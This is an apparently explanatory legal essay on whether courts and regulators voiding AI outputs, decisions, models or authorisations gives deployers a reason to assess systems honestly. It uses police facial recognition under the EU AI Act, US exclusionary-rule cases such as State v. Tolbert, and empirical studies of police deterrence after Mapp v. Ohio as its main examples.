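# Voiding the results of noncompliant AI deployments as an enforcement incentive

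## What it means to void the results of an AI deployment

A voiding remedy is a legal measure that cancels the effect of what a noncompliant process produced, or destroys the output itself. Courts used such remedies long before AI. They exclude evidence that police obtained through an unlawful search, and they set aside decisions that an official had no power to make. When an organisation breaks the rules in building or using an AI system, a court or regulator can void the system's results, and sometimes the system itself.

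Two claims support voiding as a way to enforce AI law. The first is that an organisation that could lose the results of a deployment has a stronger reason to examine the system honestly beforehand than one that faces only a fine. The second concerns machine unlearning, a group of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. If these techniques work, a regulator could order a developer to remove unlawfully used data and expect the developer to comply.

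Suppose a police force in an EU country wants to compare faces from street cameras with a watchlist of wanted people. The law requires a written risk assessment before first use. An officer copies most of it from the supplier's brochure and from another force's assessment of different software. Nobody tests the system. The force switches it on, and officers arrest a man whom it has correctly matched to the watchlist. The EU's AI Act, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces in its original form, calls the force the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The company that developed the software and put it on the market is the provider.

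Essex Police's use of facial recognition in England is a real case that comes close. By May 2025 the force had scanned 1.7 million faces from camera vans in more than 50 deployments and made nearly 70 arrests. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported that the force's equality assessment relied on tests of another product. The force had bought its software from Corsight, but it justified its match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match, with laboratory tests of an NEC algorithm that two other forces use. The assessment also repeated a supplier's figure for low bias that applied to one-to-one checks, like those at passport gates. A police camera compares each face with a whole watchlist, so false matches have many more chances to occur. Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, called the assessment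 the product of "a cut-and-paste exercise". The force replied that its contract obliged the supplier to ensure sufficient testing, and that it had recorded only one false positive, which led to no arrest.

### Outputs, decisions, models and authorisations

The most direct thing to void is the system's output, here the record that a passing face resembles an entry on the watchlist. A court can bar prosecutors from using the match, or an authority can order the police to delete it. The AI Act requires deletion in some cases, such as when an authority refuses to approve live face matching that the police have already begun.

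A decision is an action that a person or body takes based on an AI system's output. For example, a welfare agency's system may calculate that a claimant was overpaid, and the agency then issues a debt. A court that annuls this decision cancels the debt. Voiding an output does not always undo the decision that followed it. If police arrested a wanted man after a facial recognition match, but a shop worker had also recognised him, they might have had grounds to arrest him anyway. A court would then have to work out how much the match contributed to the arrest.

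The model is the trained system that produced the output. Regulators have ordered developers to destroy models that were built from unlawfully obtained data. Such an order would be a poor fit for the police example, because the force is at fault for its paperwork and its failure to test. The model belongs to the supplier, and other forces with sound assessments may depend on it.

A remedy can also withdraw or annul the authorisation to operate. Under Article 5 of the AI Act (Osborne Clarke, 2026, with the July 2026 amendments marked), a police force needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority to identify people live in public places. In urgent cases, it may start first and apply within 24 hours. Approval depends on a completed fundamental rights assessment. Suppose a court later finds the assessment worthless. If national law lets it withdraw the approval from that day on,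 the live identification stops but little else changes. Annulling the approval from the start would go much further, because every earlier scan would lose its legal basis.

### How voiding differs from other remedies

Unlike voiding, other remedies leave in place a match already on file. A police force that pays a fine can keep using the match. Damages compensate victims for their loss, so a fugitive whom the system identified correctly may have little to claim. An injunction forbids only the next deployment.

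Stopping future use of a system leaves the results of past use in place, as the Essex Police case shows. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the force last deployed its system on 26 August 2025. The force had commissioned two independent studies. One indicated that the system was more likely to identify Black participants correctly than others, while the other found no statistically significant disparity. The force paused deployments, worked with the supplier on the software, and in March 2026 said it was ready to start again. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) put the number of faces scanned before the pause at 2.5 million. No court had ordered the pause, but an injunction would also have governed only when and how the force could deploy the system next, and would have let the force keep whatever the earlier deployments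 yielded.

A product recall also affects only the future use of a system. Under the AI Act, a recall means returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, while a withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The provider of a recalled system still has the model and can repair the system and supply it again. After a model deletion order, the provider would have to train a new model.

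These remedies combine easily. A judge could exclude the match while a regulator fines the force and forbids further use.

### The assessment before deployment

A pre-deployment assessment is a documented examination of an AI system's risks, accuracy and legality, completed before anyone uses the system. European law has two main kinds. The older is the data protection impact assessment, which the body in charge of processing personal data must write when the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Police forces must do this under the Law Enforcement Directive, and most other organisations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

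The newer form is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. The duty falls on public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk system, and on firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, the deployer must set out:

- the process in which the system will serve;
- how long and how often it will run;
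- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

This general duty does not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for this class of high-risk systems, sixteen months later than originally planned, and 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

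A poor assessment can make a deployment unlawful even if the system identifies people correctly. In August 2020 the UK Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its data protection assessment was inadequate. The force had also neglected its duty to consider discrimination, which the court described as a "duty of process and not outcome". On that reasoning, the imaginary force could not defend itself by showing that it had arrested the right man.

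Copying an assessment is not in itself a violation, however. Article 27 lets a deployer rely, "in similar cases", on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. Since the July 2026 amendments, a deployer writing a fundamental rights assessment may also cross-refer to the data protection assessment or paste in the relevant parts. Under the previous wording, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* preserves, the fundamental rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection assessment. The copied form in the example is a violation because the cases are not similar. The borrowed text describes different software and different streets. A court that wants to void results because of a bad assessment therefore has to judge the assessment's quality, which is harder than checking that the document exists.

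Someone who works for the organisation that wants the system writes the impact assessment. In Essex, the version table in *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026) lists a detective superintendent as author of the two latest versions. Few people read the assessment. Under Article 27, the deployer sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. For law enforcement, that is the data protection authority. Most public deployers must also enter a summary of the findings in a public EU database, but police forces register in a closed section and do not have to include the summary. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for the documents when their work requires it, but these rules do not automatically give the arrested man access to them.

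An author in this position has good reasons to keep the assessment thin. Testing costs money and delays a system that senior officers want. A regulator or a defence lawyer can quote a frank entry about error rates, while a reader who is short of staff is unlikely to notice a vague one.

The best evidence on current practice is the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Respondents in law enforcement did not agree that such an assessment was necessary, and none of them mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to a defence. One deployer in the welfare sector expected both "people who do not want to do this too carefully" and organisations that lack the competence to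 do it. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) likewise lists knowledge gaps and the "potential for minimal compliance" among the weaknesses of self-assessment.

The interviews ended in early 2025, well before any deployer had to comply with Article 27, so they cannot show how people behave under the duty. They also suggest that thin assessments result from ignorance at least as much as from calculation. The threat of losing results may lead an author who knows that the assessment is thin to improve it, but an author who has never thought about the presumption of innocence will still not know what to look for.

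### Is nullity a sanction?

Treating voiding as an incentive faces an old objection from legal philosophy. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin described laws as commands backed by threats. Rules about wills and contracts fit this description poorly because they don't command anyone to do anything. A person who never makes a will has broken no law. A defender of Austin can reply that nullity is the threat behind these rules. A will without two witnesses has no effect, and people find witnesses to avoid that outcome, much as they obey the criminal law to avoid prison.

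H. L. A. Hart rejected the reply in *The Variety of Laws*, the third chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His first point, which he thought minor, was that nullity is not always unwelcome. Someone sued by a creditor over a contract they signed while under age is glad to find it void. His more serious point was that criminal law is meant to suppress the conduct it punishes, whereas contract law is not meant to suppress informal promises and merely leaves them unenforceable. Hart compared this to the scoring rules of a game, which are not designed to eliminate every move except kicking goals.

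His last argument is that the rule against assault would still be an intelligible standard of conduct without its punishment, but nothing would be left of the two-witness rule without nullity, because that rule consists in laying down what makes a will valid.

Kramer, in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* (2023), finds Hart's subtraction argument stronger than his argument about suppressing conduct, which Kramer thinks Hart overstated. The law makes a contract invalid if a party is too young or of unsound mind, partly to deter others from exploiting such people. Nullity in these cases often serves as a sanction. Under Kramer's correction, Hart's distinction still holds for legislatures and games, but it allows for rules that use invalidity to discourage conduct.

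Hart's test sorts the AI rules fairly well. Article 27 imposes a duty to assess, which would still make sense if breaching it had no consequence. A legislature that made matches from an unassessed system unusable in court would in effect be adding a sanction, since the rule would be separable from the duty and meant to discourage breach. The authorisation in Article 5 is closer to the example of the will. A completed assessment is one of the conditions for granting it, so invalidity is part of the rule that creates the power to authorise. A police force may still fear that invalidity, as Kramer's contract example suggests.

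Voiding works as a sanction only if the body that skimped on the assessment bears the loss, expects it, and values what it loses. A detective who needs the match at trial meets these conditions. A force that uses its cameras mainly to locate people, and seldom relies on a match in court, would lose little if the match were excluded. Delay weakens the threat further. Hart observed that a court order made without jurisdiction stands until a higher court quashes it, and an unlawful automated debt can likewise remain payable until somebody challenges it.

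### The argument in five premises

The case for voiding as an enforcement incentive depends on five premises. Whether each one holds may depend on what is being voided. For example, deleting a face match from a police database is simple, but removing the influence of one set of photographs from a trained model is a research problem.

1. **The remedy removes what the violation gained.** The force wanted a conviction. If a court excludes the match but convicts on other evidence that the match led to, the force has kept most of its gain.
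2. **That loss outweighs a likely fine.** The comparison has to count the probability of each sanction as well as its size.
3. **Deployers respond by assessing honestly.** The force could instead write a longer document with no more testing behind it, or conceal the part that face matching played in the arrest.
4. **Developers and deployers can carry out the order, and somebody else can check that they did.** For models, this premise depends heavily on machine unlearning.
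5. **The cost to others is tolerable.** Excluding a correct match may let a guilty man go free, and deleting a model may take a service away from people who had no part in the violation.

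## Discarding AI outputs and excluding evidence

The output is the easiest part of an AI deployment to void. The EU AI Act's *Article 5*, which has applied since February 2025, already requires police in the EU to delete some unapproved face matches. But the Act does not regulate what evidence a criminal court may admit. National courts decide that, and American courts have been excluding evidence for more than a century.

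### Live face matching under the AI Act

Article 5 prohibits police from using biometric systems to identify people live in public places, with three exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the permitted purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
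- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious offences listed in the Act, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

Police cannot use any of these exceptions until their country passes a law permitting it. A watchlist of everyone with an outstanding warrant would be too broad, because it would include people wanted for minor offences.

The force must then take these steps:

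1. It completes a fundamental rights impact assessment and registers the system in the EU database.
2. It asks a judge or an independent authority to approve the particular use.
3. The judge approves only if the evidence shows that the use is necessary and proportionate, with strict limits on its duration, its location and the people it targets.
4. The force uses the system only to confirm the identity of the person it is looking for, and notifies the market surveillance and data protection authorities.
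5. Officers check the match before they act on it. Nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, two trained people must separately confirm the identification.

In an emergency, the force can postpone registration as well as approval, but it must still have completed the assessment. It must apply for approval within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, the force must stop immediately and delete "all the data, as well as the results and outputs of that use".

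If a judge refuses approval, police cannot keep a match just because it was correct or the crime was serious. Suppose a force's software identifies a murder suspect on a Saturday evening and officers arrest him. On Sunday the judge refuses approval because the force's assessment describes different software. The force must delete the match, but Article 5 does not settle whether police can keep a knife they found in the man's pocket.

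### When no judge has refused

Article 5's deletion rule applies only when a judge refuses approval, so it doesn't cover the results of a force that never asked for it. That force's use of the system is still illegal, and it may face a fine if its country allows fines against public bodies.

A false assessment leaves a similar gap, because a judge who approves the use after reading invented accuracy figures has again not refused it. Article 5 requires the force to have completed an assessment and directs the judge to examine whether the use is necessary and proportionate, but it does not expressly direct the judge to check the assessment's claims. When the Future of Privacy Forum published its analysis, the European Commission had not yet issued a template for these assessments, so judges had no official format to compare one with.

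The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, partly fills both gaps. Its Article 16 requires police to erase personal data they have processed unlawfully, but if they must keep the data as evidence, they restrict its use instead. A police force could therefore argue that it should keep the match that a prosecutor wants to use.

### Searches of recorded footage

Article 26(10) of the AI Act covers retrospective identification, in which police take a face from recorded footage and search for it in a database. It applies from 2 December 2027, like the other duties for this class of high-risk system. Police who search for a particular suspect or convicted person this way must request approval from a judge or other authority beforehand or within 48 hours. If approval is refused, the police must stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked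 to it.

Police do not need approval, however, for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception appears to cover a detective who has a clear video of a robbery but does not know the robber's name. If so, police can run the search to identify the robber without asking a judge, and since no judge can refuse the request, this rule cannot lead to the results being deleted. The force must still document each use in the police file, which a court can later examine.

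### Admissibility in European courts

Deleting a match does not necessarily keep it out of a trial. An officer may remember it, or a prosecutor may already have a printed copy. Whether a court can hear this evidence depends mainly on national law.

The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in *Prokuratuur* (2021), a case about phone records that Estonian investigators had obtained with only a prosecutor's approval. National courts must treat breaches of EU law no more leniently than similar breaches of domestic law, and their rules must not make EU rights practically impossible to exercise. At a minimum, judges must disregard unlawfully obtained data if the accused cannot comment on it effectively, it comes from a technical field outside the judges' knowledge, and it is likely to have a dominant influence on their findings.

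A defendant whom police found through face matching could try to rely on this standard. To challenge the match, he would need to know how often the system makes mistakes with similar cameras and watchlists. An assessment copied from another force would not contain those figures.

The European Court of Human Rights gives defendants less protection. In *Khan v. United Kingdom* (2000), it held that a secret police recording had violated a man's privacy but that using it to convict him was fair. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it found that Moscow police had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition to find and arrest him, and it awarded him compensation.

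Judges' options vary by country. Dutch judges can respond to an unlawful investigation by excluding evidence or shortening the sentence. English judges may exclude evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. A police force therefore cannot be sure that a bad assessment would lead a court to exclude the match.

### The American exclusionary rule

The US Supreme Court established the federal exclusionary rule in *Weeks v. United States* (1914). A federal marshal had taken letters from Fremont Weeks's home without a warrant, and the Court held that prosecutors could not use them. *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920) extended the rule to evidence derived from an unlawful search or seizure. Federal agents had unlawfully seized a company's papers and photographed them. After a judge ordered the papers' return, prosecutors used what they had learned to demand them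 again by subpoena. The Court rejected this, though it allowed the government to prove the same facts with evidence from an independent source. In 1961 it applied the exclusionary rule to state courts too.

The court has since narrowed the rule considerably. *United States v. Leon* (1984) created the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence if police reasonably relied on a warrant later found invalid. The exception does not apply if an officer obtained the warrant by knowingly or recklessly making false statements.

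*Herring v. United States* (2009) is especially relevant to police technology. Officers in Alabama arrested a man because a neighbouring county's database still listed a warrant that the county had withdrawn five months earlier. The court admitted the drugs and gun the officers found. It reserved exclusion for conduct that is deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent, and in some circumstances for recurring or systemic negligence.

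*Herring* would weaken the threat of exclusion for many poor AI assessments. An officer who trusts a match from a system that headquarters approved is like the officers who trusted the county's database. A superintendent who knowingly copied the assessment would be in a worse position than one who did not understand what it required. The EU's fundamental rights agency found that such ignorance is common among deployers, so the good-faith exception could protect many of the police forces that most need to improve.

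### When the duty comes from a statute

The good-faith exception matters only if police have violated the Constitution, and skipping a risk assessment that a statute requires does not by itself violate it. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), police arrested a man for driving with a suspended licence when state law required them to issue a summons instead. They searched him and found cocaine. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the cocaine as evidence because an arrest based on probable cause satisfies the Constitution even if state law forbids it.

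*United States v. Caceres* (1979) concerned a duty closer to an assessment. A tax agent had recorded conversations with a man suspected of bribery without the approval that the agency's own rules required. The court admitted the recordings and worried that agencies might write fewer rules to restrain themselves if every breach of an internal rule led to exclusion. Similarly, a police force that risks losing evidence whenever it breaks its own AI testing policy may adopt a weaker one.

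A legislature can avoid these limits by writing exclusion into the statute, as Congress did for wiretaps in 1968. The Supreme Court then had to decide which breaches of the wiretap law were serious enough to require exclusion. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), it excluded recordings because the official who approved the wiretap application had no power to do so. In *United States v. Chavez*, decided the same day, it allowed the recordings because the attorney general had approved the application, even though the paperwork named someone else. A court applying a similar test might exclude a match if nobody had assessed the AI system, but not if the assessment merely had the wrong date.

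Maine's 2021 facial surveillance law (Title 25, section 6001) lets officials search for a face only for certain purposes, such as identifying an unknown person whom they have probable cause to suspect of a serious crime. If officials break the law's limits, they must delete the results on discovery and cannot use them as evidence. This penalty depends on why and how they searched, not on whether anyone tested the system beforehand.

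In 2022, Virginia's legislature barred police from using a facial recognition match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, but let defendants use a match to show their innocence. The bar applied even if the police had followed every rule, so it gave them no added reason to comply.

Relying on an AI output can itself be unconstitutional. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled against arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Because there was no trial, excluding evidence could not help him, so he sued the detective for damages.

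### *State v. Tolbert*

A murder case in Cleveland shows how much a court can void because of a face match. On 14 February 2024, street cameras recorded a man following another man and shooting him. Six days later, detectives watching a live feed saw a man with a similar build, clothing and walk enter a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional police intelligence centre, which searched for the face with Clearview AI, a system that uses photographs scraped from the internet. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert.

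A detective then asked a judge for a warrant to search Tolbert's apartment. He wrote in his affidavit that police had "received an identification" from the centre. He did not mention face recognition, the other candidates or the disclaimer that the results were leads that investigators had to verify and could not use in any court filing. Officers searched the apartment and found a 9 mm pistol, clothing and several phones. A grand jury indicted Tolbert on 13 counts, including aggravated murder.

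In January 2025, the trial judge excluded all the evidence from the search, comparing the match to a tip from an anonymous informant. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, prosecutors told the court that the order had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge". An exclusion order like this takes away most of what the police gained, which is what the argument for voiding requires.

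The appeals court reversed the order in September 2025, but it did not decide whether the search was lawful. In *State v. Tolbert*, Calabrese (2025) explained that the trial judge had not made the findings that *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) requires. A court must first decide whether the officer made a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. If so, it removes the false material and asks whether the rest of the affidavit establishes probable cause. If it does not, the court must void the warrant and exclude what police found. The appeals court also asked for findings on whether the detective had presented a significant inference of his own as fact.

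On 6 January 2026, the trial judge made the *Franks* findings against the detective and excluded the evidence again. The State appealed three days later, and the ACLU of Ohio lists the case as active. One dispute is whether the affidavit could justify the search without the identification. The affidavit stated that officers had seen the suspect use the building's front door, which prosecutors say leads only to Tolbert's apartment. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) counters that the affidavit never mentioned where the door led, and that the building has three storeys and several apartments.

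The trial judge excluded the evidence because the detective had misled the court. The ruling did not depend on whether police had assessed Clearview's accuracy before using it. If the detective had described the search honestly and set out enough independent evidence, the warrant might have survived without any assessment. *Tolbert* therefore gives officers a much stronger reason to be honest with judges than to test their systems.

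Even that incentive depends on defendants finding out about the search. Tolbert's lawyers could challenge the warrant because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the use of face recognition. The ACLU's brief cites a Washington Post investigation which found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about such use. The Post examined police records from 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal cases.

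### Excluding unreliable evidence

Courts can also exclude evidence because it is unreliable, even if police obtained it lawfully. A Minnesota judge did this in *State v. Archambault* (2024), a ruling attached to the ACLU's brief. After someone stole a television from a clinic, an analyst ran a still from the clinic's cameras through the facial recognition program FaceVACS, which returned 20 booking photographs. The analyst picked out Gerald Archambault as a possible match and did not keep the search results. The judge found that neither the software nor the process consistently produced accurate results, and excluded the match. But the prosecution could continue because an independent tip had also named Archambault.

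The two kinds of exclusion reward different behaviour. If prosecutors must prove that a match is reliable, the police need error rates for the software they used, on images of similar quality. Essex Police could not have met that requirement with tests of another company's algorithm. But a force with a well-tested system could meet a reliability rule even if it had ignored every legal duty to assess the system's effects on people's rights.

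A reliability rule also matters only when someone offers the output as evidence. In *Tolbert*, the State did not plan to show the jury the face match, so the trial judge held no hearing on its scientific validity. Prosecutors wanted to present the pistol, and its reliability as evidence does not depend on the reliability of the match.

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. The rule covers experts who use AI but does not clearly apply when a party presents an AI output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a face recognition match presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button". Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, describes the same gap in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He writes that no evidence rule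 squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the standards for experts to AI outputs. The version that the committee redrafted in May 2026 would require the party offering the output to show that:

- it will help the judge or jury;
- it is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
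- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof of reliability. During public consultation, some commentators suggested using unbiased validation tests instead of an expert. If courts accepted such tests, a police force would have a direct reason to commission them.

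The proposal has stalled, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it. Furman's committee recommended no action for now. Its parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers.

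Even if the judiciary adopted Rule 707, police could still use untested systems to find suspects. The draft rule covers evidence presented at trial, and the federal rules of evidence do not apply to warrant applications. A detective could use a match from such a system to help obtain a search warrant, and prosecutors could then present only what officers found in the search.

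## Whether excluding evidence changed police behaviour

The US Supreme Court has defended the exclusionary rule chiefly as a deterrent, on the reasoning that police will make fewer unlawful searches if they expect courts to exclude what they find. Researchers have tested that claim since the 1960s, so exclusion has a longer empirical record than any other voiding remedy. The effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the searches that officers decide against. Researchers have instead counted arrests, warrants, crimes and dismissed charges, and tried to infer what officers would have done without the rule.

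### Before and after *Mapp v. Ohio*

When the Supreme Court extended the exclusionary rule to state courts in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), about half the states had to change their practice. In *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*, Oaks (1970) looked for the effect in Cincinnati police records from 1956 to 1967. Prosecutors usually prove drug, weapons and gambling offences with evidence officers find on a suspect or in a building. If Cincinnati's police had been making many unlawful searches and stopped after *Mapp*, arrests and convictions for these offences should have fallen.

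Drug and weapons convictions did not fall after *Mapp*. Gambling convictions fell from an average of 771 a year to 308, but the police had also cut their gambling raids from 242 a year to 73, starting two years before the decision. Oaks concluded that *Mapp* had made no significant difference to drug and weapons searches and had possibly affected gambling cases. However, his method could miss a real change, because officers who learned to search lawfully might arrest as many people as before.

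Law students at Columbia compared New York officers' accounts of minor drug arrests in the six months before *Mapp* with the same months a year later. Before the decision, officers in the Narcotics Bureau wrote in 35% of their reports that the suspect had hidden the drugs on his person, where they would normally have to search for them. Afterwards, they wrote this in 3%. The Bureau's arrests also halved, from 1,468 to 726. These changes would be consistent with deterrence if the missing arrests were the unlawful ones.

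Ordinary uniformed officers, by contrast, made slightly more arrests than before but explained them differently. They reported that the suspect had dropped the drugs or held them in plain view, either of which makes an arrest lawful, in 40% of cases, up from 28%. The students concluded that officers were inventing grounds for arrest. Police and prosecutors offered Oaks a more innocent explanation, that officers had started rushing at suspects, hoping to make them panic and throw the drugs away. The reports alone do not show which account is right.

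There is better evidence that *Mapp* changed how police prepared for searches. Bandes (2018) gives reason to think that police received no training in search law before they faced the threat of exclusion. According to the encyclopedia entry *Exclusionary Rule*, warrant use rose from a handful to hundreds a year in major cities in states that had not previously had the rule. Canon, in *Is The Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?*, also found large increases when he questioned police and prosecutors in many cities in the early 1970s, though few departments had kept records from before 1961 and he often had to rely on their memories.

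A warrant resembles a pre-deployment assessment because officers must set out their reasons before they act. The growth in warrants is therefore the strongest evidence in this record for voiding as a way to encourage assessment. It shows that police will do more paperwork to protect their evidence, but it reveals little about the quality of that paperwork. The affidavit in *Tolbert* shows that an officer can obtain a warrant with a misleading account.

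### Dismissed cases in Chicago

Oaks also sampled 12 days of Chicago court hearings in 1969. Judges excluded evidence against 45% of gambling defendants, 33% of drug defendants and 24% of those accused of carrying a concealed weapon, and then dismissed the charges. Illinois had adopted the exclusionary rule long before 1950, so its police had plenty of time to adjust. Oaks reasoned that a police force serious about obeying the law would not lose so many cases.

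These figures show that unlawful searches were common despite the rule, but not how common they would have been without it. The figures also depend heavily on how a city runs its courts. In Washington, D.C., judges excluded evidence in only 4% of drug felonies and 1% of weapons felonies. Prosecutors there reviewed every case before it reached court and could drop those with tainted evidence, whereas Chicago's police filed charges without such a review.

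Spiotto (1973), in *Search and Seizure*, argued that the exclusionary rule had not deterred unlawful searches in Chicago. The share of drug and gun defendants who asked judges to exclude evidence had grown between 1950 and 1970, and he thought an effective deterrent would have reduced it. The study assumes that Illinois adopted the rule during those years, but the state already had it, so the study has no data from before the rule. The drug caseload had also grown about fiftyfold, and police may have been making a different kind of arrest. Over roughly the same period, the share of gambling defendants who escaped prosecution because of an unlawful search fell from 76% to 45%, which by Spiotto's reasoning would be evidence that the rule worked.

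His more useful finding is that courts and prosecutors seldom told police departments which search practices had lost them cases. Officers who never learned why a case collapsed had little reason to change. In 25 drug cases in June 1971, nine officers repeated a type of search that a judge had already held unlawful that month.

### How many cases exclusion costs

By the 1980s the debate had shifted to how many cases were lost because of the rule. In 1982 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, reported a "major impact" in California, where search problems accounted for 4.8% of the felony arrests that prosecutors had declined to pursue. Davies (1983), in *A Hard Look at What We Know*, objected that the institute had divided the 4,130 lost cases by the 86,033 that prosecutors had rejected for any reason, instead of by all felony arrests. There were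 about 521,000 felony arrests, so the loss was 0.8%.

Davies put the rate at 2.4% for drug arrests and below 0.3% for all other arrests. Adding the cases that failed later in court brought the total to about 2.35% of felony arrests, which he considered a high estimate.

A low rate of lost cases should reassure anyone who worries that exclusion frees dangerous people, but it is poor evidence of deterrence. The rate may be low because officers obey the law, because they lie about their searches, or because judges overlook violations. Some lost cases also don't matter to the police. Davies pointed out that officers sometimes made arrests to seize contraband or to harass someone, and never expected a conviction.

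Excluding physical evidence is a severe sanction that courts rarely impose. In a study published the same year, Peter Nardulli examined 7,767 cases from nine counties. Prosecutors won convictions against 89% of defendants who tried and failed to have physical evidence excluded, but only 22% of those who succeeded. Fewer than 1% of cases involved a successful request.

### Interviews with narcotics officers

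For *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence* (1987), Myron Orfield interviewed 26 members of the Chicago police's narcotics section about how the rule had affected them. Most said they always found out when a judge excluded their evidence, usually because they were in court at the time. A senior officer and a prosecutor then went through the ruling with them. The officers said they had learned more about search law from these hearings than from training, and that losing a case had taught them to get a warrant whenever they could.

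The Chicago officers Orfield interviewed said the most important punishment was their own disappointment at losing a conviction, but an officer who lost evidence twice could also expect the department to transfer or demote them. In 1970 Oaks had been unable to find any American police agency that punished individual officers after a court excluded their evidence. If Orfield's interviewees described their department accurately, Chicago had since begun to do so, adding a personal penalty that the exclusionary rule itself does not impose.

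Orfield's study explains how exclusion could change police behaviour, but it cannot measure how much behaviour changed, because he had no comparison group and relied on officers' accounts of their own conduct. The narcotics section also lost evidence more often than most units, so its officers had unusually strong reason to learn from exclusion. Even there, some officers admitted that they would knowingly make an unlawful search to get drugs off the street, and that police sometimes lied to keep evidence from being excluded.

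### Crime rates after *Mapp*

*Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates* (Atkins and Rubin, 2003) compared 24 states that *Mapp* had forced to adopt the exclusionary rule with 24 that already had it. Most earlier studies lacked such a comparison group. The paper's economic model predicted that police would replace some searches with methods they considered less effective, and that crime would rise.

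Crime rose more in the states that had to change. According to Rubin's summary in Prairie Pundit's *The high cost of the exclusionary rule* (2009), the estimated increases were 3.9% for larceny, 4.4% for car theft, 6.3% for burglary, 7.7% for robbery and 18% for assault. The increase in murder was small and statistically insignificant.

If these estimates are right, exclusion did change police behaviour, but it also increased crime considerably. The study infers the change in searches from the change in crime, so it doesn't show whether police gave up only unlawful searches or lawful ones too. Oddly, the largest effect is on assault, which Oaks had listed among the crimes where defendants rarely ask a court to exclude evidence. Fewer street searches might have left more weapons in circulation, but something else that changed in those states in the 1960s could just as well have caused the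 difference.

Dripps (2010) examined the worry that the rule makes police too cautious by looking at how often different kinds of search find anything. Overly cautious police would search only when they were nearly certain of finding something, so their searches would seldom fail. Dripps found no sign of such caution, and concluded that the existing remedies deter too little where police have little to lose from a violation.

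Together, the studies give good reason to believe that exclusion led to more training and more warrants. They do not show whether it reduced unlawful searches overall, and the New York reports suggest that its effect varied even between units of the same force.

### Damages instead of exclusion

Critics of the exclusionary rule have long proposed making police pay damages for unlawful searches. Oaks favoured this approach and pointed to Toronto, where courts admitted unlawfully seized evidence but people could sue the police with a real chance of success. One court awarded $2,500 for two days' confinement without cause. Ontario law also made a police chief personally liable for wrongs that officers committed on duty. Oaks's evidence that this system deterred police misconduct came largely from brief conversations with Toronto officials, who had reason to think well of it.

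Christopher Slobogin worked out an American version in *Why Liberals Should Chuck the Exclusionary Rule* (1999). It has five parts:

- a fixed schedule of damages for every constitutional violation;
- personal liability for officers who break the law knowingly or recklessly;
- liability for the department in all other cases;
- legal assistance at the state's expense;
- a judge, not a jury, to decide the claim.

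Each part addresses a known weakness of ordinary lawsuits. For example, someone whom police searched for ten minutes and released could prove almost no financial loss. A fixed schedule of damages would still give that person something to recover, and state-funded lawyers would make it possible to sue. Slobogin argued that the scheme would deter violations better than exclusion does, encourage the use of warrants and reduce perjury. It would also help innocent people, whom exclusion does not help because they have no trial.

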